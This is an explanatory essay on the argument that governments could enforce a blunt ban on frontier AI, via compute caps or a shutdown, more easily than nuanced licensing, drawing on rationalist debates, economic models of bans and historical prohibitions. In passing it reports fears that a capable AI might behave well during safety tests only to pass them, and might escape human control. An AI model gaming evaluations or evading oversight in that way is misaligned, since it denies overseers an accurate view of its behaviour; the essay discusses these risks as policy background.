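# The argument that governments can enforce blunt AI bans but not nuanced regulation

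## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Some of the people who most want governments to forbid the development of more powerful AI have a low opinion of governments. They usually reconcile these views by arguing that a ban is simpler than good regulation, so a state that would botch a licensing scheme might still manage a ban. Most of them write in or near the rationalist community, a loose network around the web forum LessWrong and a handful of blogs, whose members have debated for about two decades whether an AI far more capable than people would escape human control and kill everyone. Many of them lean libertarian. They think regulators bungled drug approval, housing, nuclear power and the Covid-19 pandemic, but they want the same governments to stop companies from building frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day.

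Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, call for a worldwide ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they deeply distrust regulators. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the book's website, says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kills far more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by blocking bad ones, that zoning has helped to make housing too expensive, and that onerous rules essentially destroyed the American nuclear industry. *Pause For Thought*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2023), adds the example of San Francisco, whose regulators almost never approve new housing. Others point to the pandemic, and to the failure to restrict gain-of-function research, experiments that can make viruses more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect officials to do better with AI by default. *Won't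 the situation get better once governments get more involved?* describes policymakers in Washington who assume that the companies have their systems under control, and people in the industry who assume that regulation will take care of the danger.

### The terms

A *blunt prohibition* forbids an activity outright or above a fixed threshold, with few exceptions and little need for officials to use judgement. *Nuanced regulation* allows the activity on conditions that officials must assess case by case. *State capacity* is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. *Regulatory capture* occurs when a rule or agency is made to serve the firms it is meant to restrain.

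Most of the rules in dispute apply to *compute*, the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Engineers count it in *FLOP*, or arithmetic operations. A *training run* is the process of producing an AI model on many chips at once, and its size is measured in total FLOP. A *compute cap* is a legal limit on that total, or on the number of chips anyone may gather in one place. A *development halt* is a ban on building AI systems more capable than those that exist. The main alternative among people who share the worry is a *controlled takeoff*, in which governments let frontier development continue slowly under joint supervision. *Verification* is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it.

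Alexander's piece, a summary of a 2023 debate among people who all took the danger of AI seriously, gives an example of each kind of rule. The blunt one would ban any model that takes more training compute than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. To enforce it, an inspector only needs to know how much compute a model's training takes. The nuanced one came from David Manheim, who proposed an agency like the FDA that would let small systems through easily and test frontier models for danger, for instance by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. Its inspectors would have to decide which tests to run and which results count as too dangerous. Some participants also feared that a sufficiently capable AI might behave well during a test in order to pass it.

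### From a compute threshold to a worldwide halt

An early form of the argument appeared in a 2022 LessWrong discussion of whether anyone could get a law passed against artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people in every area. One participant asked what such a law would say and raised problems with several options. An office that reviews code before anyone may run it would need staff who can tell AGI code from other code. Lawyers looking for offenders would mostly catch people who work in public. The American road-safety regulator, for example, knew to send the programmer George Hotz a cease-and-desist letter only because he was uploading videos of his work. A law against AI that murders people would add little to the law against murder, and it would not affect a developer who sincerely expects the program to be harmless.

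The reply was that if an AGI project costs more than a billion dollars, perhaps fewer than twenty Western firms could attempt one, and each would have a reason to report a rival that cheats. Overseeing them would be a far smaller job than overseeing all of finance. The sceptic partly agreed, saying that a rule against using more than a set amount of compute without going to a government office had a better chance than a rule that depends on concepts, provided that AGI does take that much compute and that regulators also watch for other ways of assembling it, such as volunteers' home computers or secret government computers.

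The rule in that exchange requires anyone above the line to visit an office, but it is not a ban, because the office's decision could be as nuanced as any drug review. The sceptic preferred a line that officials can measure to one they must interpret, and a measurable line can be used for rules other than prohibitions.

Yudkowsky proposed the prohibition itself in March 2023, in a TIME magazine article written days after a widely signed open letter asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause. He argued that six months was far too short, because making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the closure of the large clusters of GPUs (the chips on which companies train AI), a record of every GPU sold, and a ceiling on training compute that would fall as better algorithms let developers train equally capable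 systems with less. The ban would not exempt governments or militaries, and states would have to be willing to use force against a country that defied it.

Yudkowsky wrote that, given unlimited freedom to write laws, he might exempt AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and short of the point where a system talks or plans. He would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters even slightly. He did not say why, and his case in the passage rests on how deadly the technology would be, not on inept officials. His readiness to drop the exemption fits the argument about clumsy states, because someone would have to decide whether a given model is still only a biology model, but that reading is an inference. His preference for simplicity has also softened. By 2025 he and Soares were writing, on the page of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone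 Dies where they complain about the FDA, that they favour carve-outs for medical AI under adequate oversight, as long as it avoids dangerous generality, and that better verification could let a wider set of activities continue. Those terms would again require an official to decide what counts as dangerous generality.

An argument in Alexander's 2023 summary starts from the same low view of regulators but recommends a different policy. He wrote that regulation "fails in a predictable direction": it usually stops the bad thing, but it also stops many good things. By his account, the United States has had no major nuclear accident since it set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, because the commission let almost nobody build a reactor. (This apparently leaves out the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.) An AI regulator with that record would slow progress by orders of magnitude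 or stop it, which would be depressing if the worry were spam but acceptable if it were extinction. On this view, a clumsy state doesn't need a blunt ban, because it can stifle the industry with an ordinary licensing law.

Matthew Barnett, a sceptic about pauses, had described the same route in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). Governments might write a permanent ban into law, extend a temporary one (as Germany did with a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011), or impose restrictions so strict that they work as a ban (roughly as the United States has done with nuclear energy). But in a reply that Alexander printed, Barnett argued that an AI ban would have to go further than these precedents. A city can forbid almost all new housing while the next city keeps building, but banning AI in America achieves little if developers can train the same system in Switzerland.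 He therefore considered an AI ban a much more radical proposal than past extensions of regulation.

### The dispute over capture

Alexander's argument assumes that a clumsy regulator will obstruct the firms that matter. Firms with money and lawyers may instead get the agency to obstruct their smaller rivals. An exchange on LessWrong in April 2024 centred on this possibility.

Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argued that people who fear AI should not want governments involved. He reasoned that politicians will neglect the risk of extinction, as they neglect public debt and climate change, because nearly all the harm from an extinction would fall outside any one country's borders and after any one politician's term. They have stronger reasons to seek military advantage and to please small, well-organised groups. He cited nuclear technology, which governments regulated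 strictly and restricted for civilian use while racing each other to build bombs. He also cited the American environmental movement of the 1970s, which won about as much as lobbyists for AI safety could hope for. One of its victories, the National Environmental Policy Act, now holds up solar and wind farms and high-speed rail, while oil, gas and highways have exemptions.

Tabarrok used the environmental example to criticise schemes that would approve AI models one by one, as the Act does with construction projects. A flat ban avoids some of that criticism, but his point about armies still applies, because governments would write any exemption for military programmes, and that exemption would let the most dangerous race continue.

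Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, answered that advocates of regulation knew all this. He said that regulation often misfires, but that a world that does not regulate AGI is in even worse trouble. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted that they had thought it through. He had seen hardly anything in writing on how capture might raise the risk from AI, and he disliked arguments that a terrible measure is acceptable because the alternative is doom. He thought the regulation that the most pessimistic people consider sufficient had a significant chance of causing its own catastrophe. It might do so through totalitarianism, or because governments would be worse than companies at alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

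Kokotajlo replied that he had raised capture with Ngo many times and thought he had called it the most likely outcome. He compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. Even with a large audience, he would not call for more AI regulation in general. At a minimum, he wanted companies to be required to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project, and to publish their case for believing that their AIs have the intended goals and limits. At the other end of the range, he favoured a single AGI project under the United Nations, whose member states would vote on each major new training run.

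He would have been quite happy with a pause but did not expect one, because he thought the corporations were too powerful. He considered some of the other proposals strictly better and more feasible, but also more complicated and easier to corrupt. A pause appealed to him because it would be "harder to get regulatory-captured than something more nuanced." This is the clearest statement of the capture argument. In practice, he feared a selective pause, in which rules built around safety tests and remedies end up binding everyone except the large leading companies.

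That answer does not resolve Ngo's worry about totalitarianism, because a rule can be hard for firms to bend and still give a dangerous amount of power to the state that enforces it. Yudkowsky and Soares took up the point later, in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*. They argue that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology, and that one more ban would no more bring on totalitarianism than nuclear arms treaties did. Their reply holds only while a cutting-edge system takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a huge supply of electricity. If chips and algorithms keep improving, they think meaningful AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in perhaps ten years, and a ban that began then would have to reach much further into ordinary life.

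### Shutdown against controlled takeoff

By 2025, part of the argument was among people who already wanted strong international limits but disagreed about which ones. Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong site, compared a global shutdown with a global controlled takeoff. Both plans begin with governments gathering GPUs and similar chips in places that others can easily monitor. That is an enormous political undertaking, and Arnold thought a world that had managed it would be taking AI seriously enough to make other difficult measures feasible. If so, there is much less reason to regard a shutdown as impossible.

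He then asked what each plan needs in order to work. Under a controlled takeoff, the supervising body has to tell safe training runs from unsafe ones, or at least safer from less safe. It also has to avoid becoming a captured bureaucracy whose staff know nothing about AI and use the agreement to hand out favours. A shutdown has a flat rule against large training runs, whatever confusion remains beyond that. Arnold added that a call for everyone to stop makes a better Schelling point, an option parties converge on because it stands out, than a call for everyone to slow down and do what they can with current safety techniques.

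He hedged this heavily. Some versions of a shutdown would also forbid research on algorithms, so someone would have to decide whether a piece of theoretical safety work counts as forbidden research. He rated a controlled takeoff as much better than the present course, and concluded only that he was not convinced it would be politically easier than a shutdown.

Most of his readers' objections were not about simplicity. One reader accepted that a shutdown is easier to specify but still thought a controlled takeoff more viable, because ageing leaders may gamble on an AI that could extend their lives, and would continue government projects while private ones were banned. Another pointed out that a shutdown can end after an election or a shift of power between countries, and that the world might then rush through the dangerous stage of AI development with about as much risk as before. A successful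 controlled takeoff would slow that stage down.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason why supervision would weaken even without corruption. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* they imagine the head of an international AI institute, who would have to refuse thousands of research proposals from optimists promising vast wealth and a cure for cancer. They fear that this person would come to see approving research as part of the job. Their examples are Chernobyl, where operators went ahead with a safety test after three earlier attempts had not succeeded, and the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched after three postponements in quick succession, when another delay would have been embarrassing. They admit they know less about institutions than about machine intelligence, and two disasters chosen for their similarity cannot show how long an official would keep refusing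 proposals.

Their own complaints about regulators also conflict with this account. American nuclear regulators and San Francisco housing officials judged case by case and still kept saying no for decades. They seem to differ from NASA's managers in their task. The managers were there to launch shuttles, while the regulators were held responsible for accidents and got no credit for power stations. So the Chernobyl and Challenger cases are evidence against an international institute whose purpose is to build AI, but much weaker evidence against a licensing agency whose only purpose is to prevent harm. Regulatory capture remains the better objection to such an agency.

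### Law and predictable force

Yudkowsky (2026) makes his fullest attempt to reconcile a ban with his politics in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April. He starts from a libertarian idea that he learned as a child and still holds, that all government rests on violence. He now distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid, because it comes from a few known sources with learnable rules, from force that they cannot. For example, people can avoid the force behind tax law by paying their taxes. He wrote the essay partly in response to an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He argues that private violence of that sort would not work, because it frightens the public and because other people or companies would buy the chips if one executive or company were gone.

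The law he wants would stop AI capabilities from growing past a line "drawn sharply and conservatively". All the expensive specialised chips would be kept in a limited number of data centres and run only under international supervision. He wants a sharp line because nobody knows how many more steps are safe, and he does not cite official incompetence as a reason. When the promoters of a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre abroad, and they later added a limit on exporting GPUs. He concluded that politicians are sometimes a lot more sensible than the angry libertarian writing of earlier decades had led him to think.

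The essay's case for why a libertarian could accept the ban therefore doesn't depend on governments being clumsy. For a libertarian who fears arbitrary state power, a clear rule that everyone can learn leaves less room for it than a licence that an official may grant or withhold. A reader replied under the essay that real states are often capricious, and that prosecutors' discretion always allows exceptions to the written rules. That objection is stronger against the supervised data centres, where somebody must approve what the chips do, than against the rule itself.

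Yudkowsky also argues that the rule must hold everywhere. If only five per cent of AI research were shut down, he says, everyone would still die, just slightly later. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes a related point with an invented story. In it, a film about a murderous AI scares the United States into shutting its AI laboratories and banning whatever is ambiguous. The country still cannot rule out AI research elsewhere, and it has lost its own standing in the field. Yudkowsky proposes a treaty, with nuclear non-proliferation as the precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of that regime even though they hated each other, and it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades without a world dictatorship.

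### Several claims under one name

The 2022 discussion is about competence, since officials need less skill to count chips or FLOP than to judge what a model might do. Kokotajlo's remark is about capture, which could happen even if officials were highly skilled. Arnold's Schelling point is about agreement among the parties, which comes before enforcement. A further claim is that a rival can confirm more easily that nobody is training large models than that everybody is training them responsibly. David Krueger, an AI researcher, states the general argument in his title, "Stopping AI is easier than regulating it".

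Any of these claims can be true while another is false. An inspector with modest skill could check a cap in FLOP, even if the industry had lobbied to set it too high to restrict anyone. Countries could readily agree to stop research on algorithms but have no way to verify compliance.

The competence claim also has a confounder. Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, defends Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads. Plan A is strict but far from a flat ban. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections, companies would enter the size of their training runs in a public database, and the United States and China would gradually raise a shared ceiling on capabilities over roughly a decade. Alexander thinks states could run this without much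 strain, because American controls on medicines such as Xanax already look similar, and chip factories are fewer than Xanax factories and belong to bigger companies. If he is right, AI is easy to govern because its chips come from few places, which helps a detailed rule as much as a prohibition. Kokotajlo's group chose this detailed plan two years after he had described the appeal of a simple one.

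These writers argue that a blunt ban is easier than nuanced regulation because it has a better chance of working, is harder to capture, or is simpler to carry out. None of them makes the stronger claim that a state too inept to regulate AI would still reliably enforce a ban, which is a reconstruction. Alexander comes closest in *Pause For Thought*, where he is surprised at "how easy it is for governments to effectively ban things without even trying", but he was describing how annoying rules can stifle an activity that remains legal. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that a treaty would need real monitoring and strict enforcement.

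These writers complain that government agencies judge badly and then enforce their bad judgements effectively, so "weak" is the wrong word for the states they describe. Drug companies do not ignore the FDA but wait for years, and builders in San Francisco do not build. Someone who believes this can consistently ask the state for a ban, so long as legislators make the judgement once, in the text of the rule, and leave little of it to an agency. That resolves much of the puzzle, but it leaves open whether a state that is good at making drug companies wait would be as good at stopping a determined developer, or a foreign one.

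### The argument in numbered form

No single author sets out the following steps in full. Put together from the texts above, the argument runs:

1. Frontier AI development, if it continues as it is going, is likely enough to end in catastrophe that someone ought to stop it.
2. The companies will not stop by themselves, and only governments can make them.
3. Governments do badly with rules under which officials must judge each case, because the officials lack expertise, or firms bend them, or endless requests wear them down.
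4. A prohibition above a measurable line, with few exceptions, leaves officials little to judge.
5. Frontier AI development depends on things that officials can find and count, above all specialised chips and large data centres.
6. So governments would enforce a blunt prohibition on frontier AI development better than they would enforce nuanced regulation of it.
7. Enough governments could bring themselves to adopt the prohibition.
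8. At the level of enforcement that governments would actually reach, the prohibition would hold off the catastrophe for long enough to matter, and nuanced regulation would not.
9. So people who distrust governments should still ask them for the prohibition.

People who think the danger is low reject the argument's first step. In the thread under Tabarrok's post, Barnett put the chance of doom at not much more than ten per cent. He weighed any gain in safety from a pause against the roughly 0.7 per cent of people who die in an ordinary year, some of whom a sufficiently advanced AI might have saved. He allowed that a one-year pause might produce a larger gain than that, but doubted the mechanisms people had proposed for it. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause right around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points.

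For those who stay, distrust of government enters at step 3 and supports the argument through step 6, which is a comparison. It does not support steps 7 and 8. If anything it counts against them, since a government that neglects distant dangers is unlikely to adopt a costly ban and keep it up for decades. Suppose that a licensing agency would stop one dangerous training run in ten and a compute cap would stop four. The cap is much better, but six runs in ten would still get through, and Yudkowsky holds that one superintelligence anywhere is enough to kill everyone. The strong reconstruction addresses this problem by turning the comparison at step 6 into a guarantee, but that is the part for which these texts offer the least evidence.

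The authors disagree more about adopting a ban than about enforcing one. Arnold argued that step 7 is no harder to achieve than the agreement needed to make a controlled takeoff work. In 2024, Kokotajlo accepted that a simple rule has an advantage but rejected step 7 outright, and he put reporting duties ahead of a pause.

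## Why might a simple prohibition ask less of a state?

Economists and legal scholars compared bans with detailed regulation long before anyone proposed to ban frontier AI. Their work gives some support to the idea that a clumsy state can enforce a ban more easily than a detailed rule, but it also suggests that the advantage depends on how visible the activity is and how much people stand to gain from it.

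### Rules and standards

A speed limit and a law against driving dangerously fast aim at the same conduct. Lawyers call the speed limit a *rule* because legislators decide in advance what it forbids. They call the law against dangerous driving a *standard* because a court decides exactly what it forbids only when it hears a case.

The legal economist Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of these two kinds of law. Under either, somebody has to work out which conduct is acceptable. Legislators who write a rule do that work once, in advance. Under a standard, people have to predict what a court will decide, and the court has to work it out again when it rules. So a rule costs more to write but less to use, and it saves the most when the same situation comes up often. Thousands of drivers take the same bend every day, so it makes sense to work out a safe speed for it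 once. If the conduct is rare and takes a different form each time, legislators would waste most of the effort of writing a rule for every form. Kaplow also expects people to follow rules more closely than standards when they can cheaply find out what a rule requires before they act.

By this reckoning, frontier AI seems to suit a standard, because few companies train frontier models, they do so only occasionally, and every model differs from the last. A government could examine them one at a time. But a court that applies a standard after the event would act too late to prevent an extinction. Under a licence, like the one Manheim proposed, an official decides before the training run, but still has to judge an unfamiliar system that its developer understands better. If a rule has an advantage for AI, it is mostly that officials need less skill to apply it, since it would save them little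 work.

Kaplow distinguishes how complex a law is from when its content is decided. A tax code is very complicated but consists mostly of rules, while "drive with reasonable care" is a short standard. Similarly, an AI law with twenty bands of training compute, each with its own reporting duties, would be complicated, but an inspector with a reliable FLOP count could apply it. A one-line ban on "dangerous AI" would be blunt, but the inspector would need to be an expert. The case for a prohibition over a measurable rule therefore has to show that allowing some of the activity makes a law harder to enforce.

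### Why a ban may be easier to police than a tax

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, argue that a ban can be easier to enforce than a tax. Economists usually advise governments to tax a harmful activity, so that people who value it highly can pay and carry on, but governments often forbid or cap it instead. One of the paper's examples is the *blue law*, a ban on selling liquor on Sundays. If a Sunday tax replaced the ban, a shopkeeper could record Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector would have to go through the books to catch him. Under the ban, the inspector only has to drive past and see whether the shop is open. Any passer-by can do the same and complain to the police.

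Their model compares the costs of enforcing a ban and a tax. Every firm in an industry causes the same damage by polluting, but some earn more than the damage they cause and others earn less. If all of them operate, the total damage exceeds the total earnings. A tax equal to the damage would ideally drive out only the firms that earn less, while a ban would drive out every firm. Both policies depend on an enforcer, who may be an official hoping for promotion or a neighbour who wants clean air. The enforcer gains an amount A from each conviction. Under a ban, the enforcer can see a violation at no cost and pays c to prove it in court. Under a tax, the enforcer must first pay K to find out whether a polluting firm has paid the tax, and then c to prove that it has not.

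| Enforcer's gain from a conviction (A) | Result of a tax | Result of a ban | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than K + c | Low-earning firms leave, high-earning firms stay | The whole industry closes | Tax |
| Between c and K + c | Nobody investigates, and all firms pollute | The whole industry closes | Ban |
| Less than c | Nobody investigates, and all firms pollute | Nobody goes to court, and all firms pollute | Neither works |

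Suppose that proof costs $2,000 and finding out whether a firm has paid the tax costs $5,000 (these numbers are invented). An enforcer who gains $10,000 from a conviction will pursue tax evaders. Some firms will still evade the tax, but it gives the better result because the right firms stay in business. An enforcer who gains $4,000 will enforce only the ban, which closes firms that were worth keeping but is still better than letting the whole industry pollute. An enforcer who gains $1,000 will enforce neither.

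The case of the $1,000 enforcer counts against the strong claim that even a state too inept to regulate AI could reliably ban it. In this model, a ban helps a state whose enforcers have moderate incentives, but not one whose enforcers have no reason to go to court.

A government could try to strengthen weak incentives by paying enforcers more for convictions, but Glaeser and Shleifer warn that larger rewards tempt enforcers to bring illegitimate cases and lead courts to convict more innocent people. A clear rule helps here too, because an enforcer's superiors can easily check a case against it. They also raise the idea that a weak government should write quantity rules and let private parties enforce them. The 2022 suggestion on LessWrong that AI companies would report a cheating rival relies on the same mechanism.

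The government in this model wants what is best for society, but many people who want AI banned expect officials to serve the industry. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* contrasts Shleifer's theory that regulation is an efficient answer to problems of enforcement with the economist George Stigler's older theory that it mainly promotes private interests. If Stigler is right, a rule that is easy to enforce may just give established firms an easy way to keep others out, much like the selective pause that Kokotajlo feared.

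Proof may also cost more against a rich defendant. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) presents another model, in which people can subvert justice if they spend enough. A large AI company can spend far more on its defence than a liquor shop can. That would raise c, which an enforcer pays under a ban as well as a tax.

For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that anyone can see a violation at no cost. This is realistic for a liquor shop, which has to let customers know it is open, but a company can train a model in secret because customers don't need to know about it.

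### Discretion and transactions

In *Solutions When the Solution is the Problem*, Pritchett and Woolcock (2004) came to a related idea by asking why governments in poor countries so often fail to provide good schools, clinics and water. They sort government tasks by two properties. A task is *discretionary* if the person doing it must act on information that nobody can fully specify in advance, so a supervisor can't easily tell afterwards whether the decision was right. It is *transaction-intensive* if it takes many separate dealings, nearly always with some face-to-face contact.

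Setting an interest rate takes discretion but few transactions, and "10 smart people" can do it. Vaccination takes many transactions but little discretion, so a large bureaucracy can give its staff a script to follow. Teaching a class or treating the sick takes both many transactions and discretion. Large bureaucracies do this work worst, because they can't write a script for it and can't observe whether each employee made the right choice. If they take discretion away from teachers, they prevent some abuse but also some good teaching. Control is harder still in the public sector, because citizens have to control the government, which has to control its agencies, which have to control their staff.

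Pritchett and Woolcock put banking regulation in the same group as teaching. Close supervision of AI companies would probably belong in that group too, while counting chips in data centres looks more like vaccination.

But licensing only frontier models might require few enough decisions for a small group of experts to make, which would make it more like running a central bank's committee than a school system. A weak state would not have the thousands of skilled examiners needed to license every AI product, but it might find enough to license ten training runs a year. A ban's advantage in demanding less of the state is therefore smaller over frontier licensing than over broad regulation.

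A task can also look simpler than it is. Planners treated public water taps as an engineering problem, and many taps failed because the planners had not asked local people what they knew or wanted. Pritchett and Woolcock cite a review of 12,000 taps in which the breakdown rate was 50 per cent when the national water corporation was responsible for maintenance and 11 per cent under community control. Unlike the villagers, who had no reason to deceive the engineers, an AI company under a ban might stand to gain billions of dollars by deceiving inspectors.

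### The penalty, the prize and the chance of detection

Even a rule that inspectors can check easily will hold only if people expect to lose by breaking it. For a developer who cares only about expected money, the condition is:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the state catches and punishes the developer, F is the penalty, and G is what the developer gains by breaking the rule.

In an invented example, a developer would gain $1 billion by breaking a rule and faces a $3 billion penalty if caught. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is $2.7 billion, and the developer obeys. With a 20 per cent chance, it is $0.6 billion, and the developer breaks the rule. The break-even point is a one in three chance of detection. If the gain were $5 billion, the penalty would not deter the developer at any chance of detection, because even certain punishment would leave it $2 billion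 ahead.

A simple rule can raise p only so far, because the state must find the activity and then prove that it was illegal, and simplicity mainly helps with the proof. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that inspectors find half of all large training runs. Under a ban they can prove every case they find, so p is 50 per cent, which is as high as it can go unless inspectors find more runs. Under a finer rule they might prove only two in five of those cases, so p is 20 per cent. A developer with $1 billion to gain would obey the ban but not the finer rule.

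Under the formula, the developer keeps its gain after paying the penalty. If inspectors stop a training run before it finishes, the developer gets the gain only if it escapes detection, so it obeys when p × F > (1 − p) × G. With a 90 per cent chance of detection and $5 billion at stake, the expected penalty is $2.7 billion and the expected gain is $0.5 billion, so the developer obeys. With a 20 per cent chance, the figures are $0.6 billion and $4 billion, and it goes ahead. Early detection can therefore deter developers whom a later fine would not. Even with a 90 per cent chance of detection, though, a developer would still go ahead for a gain above $27 billion.

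A state can't simply keep raising the penalty. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, note that some offenders are "judgment proof", meaning they can't pay a large fine, so the state has to imprison them or use some other costly punishment. A start-up that owns $200 million, for example, could not pay a $3 billion fine.

What developers expect to gain by breaking a ban depends on their beliefs about AI. Those who believe a superhuman AI would kill everyone have nothing to gain by building one, so they need no penalty to deter them. The penalty has to deter those who disagree, some of whom may think the first such system would be worth trillions of dollars.

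### What a ban does to prices

The gain from breaking a ban can also change. Becker and colleagues, whose main example is the American war on drugs, explain how prohibition can raise the profits of those who evade it. Enforcement makes drugs more expensive to supply, because traffickers lose shipments, go to prison and spend money on hiding. The price rises to cover these costs, and people buy less. How much less depends on the *elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which purchases change when the price changes by one per cent.

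Estimates of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs vary widely but centre on about one-half. At that elasticity, a 10 per cent rise in price cuts consumption by about 5 per cent, so buyers spend about 5 per cent more in total. In a competitive market suppliers only just cover their costs, so this extra spending pays for the additional resources they use to produce, smuggle and hide drugs as enforcement tightens. The state's own enforcement costs also rise faster when consumption falls slowly.

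Becker and colleagues conclude that a ban is hard to justify under these conditions, even if enforcement costs the state nothing. With an elasticity of one-half, a ban is justified only if the harm to others is more than twice the value that users put on the drug. They argue that legal sale with a high tax could reduce consumption more than a ban could. The police would still have to pursue underground producers, but only until hiding became less profitable than paying the tax, at which point everyone in their model produces legally.

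Becker and colleagues were partly replying to Glaeser and Shleifer, who had argued that a drug ban may be easier to enforce than a drug tax because the drugs themselves are evidence of a crime. Becker and colleagues answer that the police have to find the drugs and punish the suppliers, which often costs enough to reverse that conclusion. The main difference between the two papers is that the polluters in Glaeser and Shleifer's model do not hide that they are operating, while the traffickers in the later model spend money on concealment for as long as it is profitable.

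The analysis of drugs only partly applies to frontier AI. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone believe its harm far exceeds twice its value to users. A tax would make little sense to them, since one developer who paid it could still cause the disaster. Some of the advice for drug enforcement would also fail. Becker and colleagues recommend concentrating on small, young and financially weak suppliers, because driving them out raises the price at the lowest cost to society, but a ban on frontier AI has to stop the largest developers.

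The effect on profits does carry over to AI. Harsher punishment raises the market price of drugs, so traffickers who avoid arrest earn more. Becker and colleagues think this helps explain how traffickers can afford to corrupt governments. The trade also passes to people who are good at evasion, as it did under American alcohol prohibition. If a ban stopped most companies from building frontier AI, an undetected developer would have fewer competitors and could charge more, so G would grow as the ban succeeded. The size of this effect depends on which substitutes remain legal. A compute cap that allowed today's models would give most customers a legal alternative, and would probably create a smaller illegal market than a ban on AI in general.

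### Working just below the line

With a clear line, people also know exactly how far they can go. In the Czech Republic, shops above a certain floor area have to close on public holidays, so an owner can close off part of a large shop and keep the rest open. Glaeser and Shleifer give the example of Mexican banks, which borrowed abroad through elaborate swap contracts after the government restricted foreign borrowing. Chip companies have designed products to fall just under export limits. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that crude rules encourage such workarounds, but argue that elaborate taxes and liability schemes can be even worse where enforcement is poor.

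Staying just under a limit is often harmless. If danger rises steadily with compute, a training run slightly below the limit is only slightly safer than one at the limit, but the limit still prevents runs a hundred times larger. The limit fails when developers find other ways to get the forbidden result, because compute is then no longer a good measure of danger. Legislators can respond by lowering the limit, which restricts more harmless work, or by adding rules against each workaround, which makes the law more complicated. Either way, they have to repeat the research that makes rules hard to write, and someone has to decide how far to move the limit. A court applying a standard can deal with a workaround that no legislator foresaw, provided the court understands it.

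### When theory favours a ban

A ban has the clearest advantage over a more nuanced rule when an activity is hard to hide but its harmfulness is hard to judge. Inspectors can find violators easily and don't have to make the judgements they are worst at. If violators can hide easily, inspectors spend most of their effort searching for them, and a ban saves little work. If officials can measure harmfulness as easily as they can see the activity, a nuanced rule is no harder to enforce and allows the harmless cases.

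Enforcers must also gain enough from a conviction to pursue one, and violators must expect to lose more than they gain, even after a successful ban raises the price of what they sell. The quantity the law limits must remain a good guide to the danger. Finally, the benefits the ban gives up must be small compared with the harm it prevents. People who expect extinction will think this condition is easily met, but others will dispute it.

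Most of these models also count a partial cut in pollution or drug use as a success, but partial success would not satisfy anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky that even one superintelligence is too many.

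## How well have governments enforced simple bans on other things?

Every country, including Afghanistan and Yemen, has stopped selling leaded petrol for cars, but the United States could not stop its citizens from drinking during Prohibition. This difference has little to do with government skill and more to do with who makes the banned product, how easily an outsider can find it, and what people can use instead.

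### Alcohol in the United States

From January 1920, the Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling, transporting or importing intoxicating drinks in the United States, but not drinking them. The law implementing it let doctors prescribe whiskey, congregations use wine in worship, and households make cider and fruit juice, which tended to ferment. Anyone with sugar and a still could break the law, and at most a few thousand federal agents had to police the whole country.

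Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from data on deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that it fell at first to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose within several years to 60 or 70 per cent. It stayed there just after repeal in 1933 and took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. The lack of a jump after repeal suggests that the law was no longer preventing much drinking, although the Depression may also have kept sales down.

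Later estimates of Prohibition's effect on drinking are smaller. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the ban had a modest effect and may even have increased drinking. He considered three explanations: drinkers cared little about price, the ban made alcohol more attractive, or suppliers could evade the ban so cheaply that prices hardly rose. He found some support for the third. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that state bans had hardly changed deaths from cirrhosis, while the national ban cut them by perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. Cirrhosis deaths are an imperfect measure of drinking, because heavy drinking can take decades to cause death.

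*Did Prohibition Really Work?* defends the ban as a public health measure and argues that it held down drinking per person long after repeal. The two sides disagree about how much drinking fell, but neither claims that it stopped entirely.

The ban also led suppliers and drinkers to switch from beer to spirits. Beer is bulky and hard to hide, so its price rose by more than 700 per cent, compared with 270 per cent for spirits, according to figures cited by the libertarian Cato Institute. A ban can therefore push people towards a stronger form of a product when that form is easier to hide.

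### CFCs, leaded petrol and opium

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, damage the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The treaty bound governments, but a small number of chemical companies had to change what they made. DuPont, the largest, promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs and went on to sell substitutes. Richer members paid poorer ones to convert their factories, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The treaty also allowed exemptions that governments had to justify, such as for asthma inhalers.

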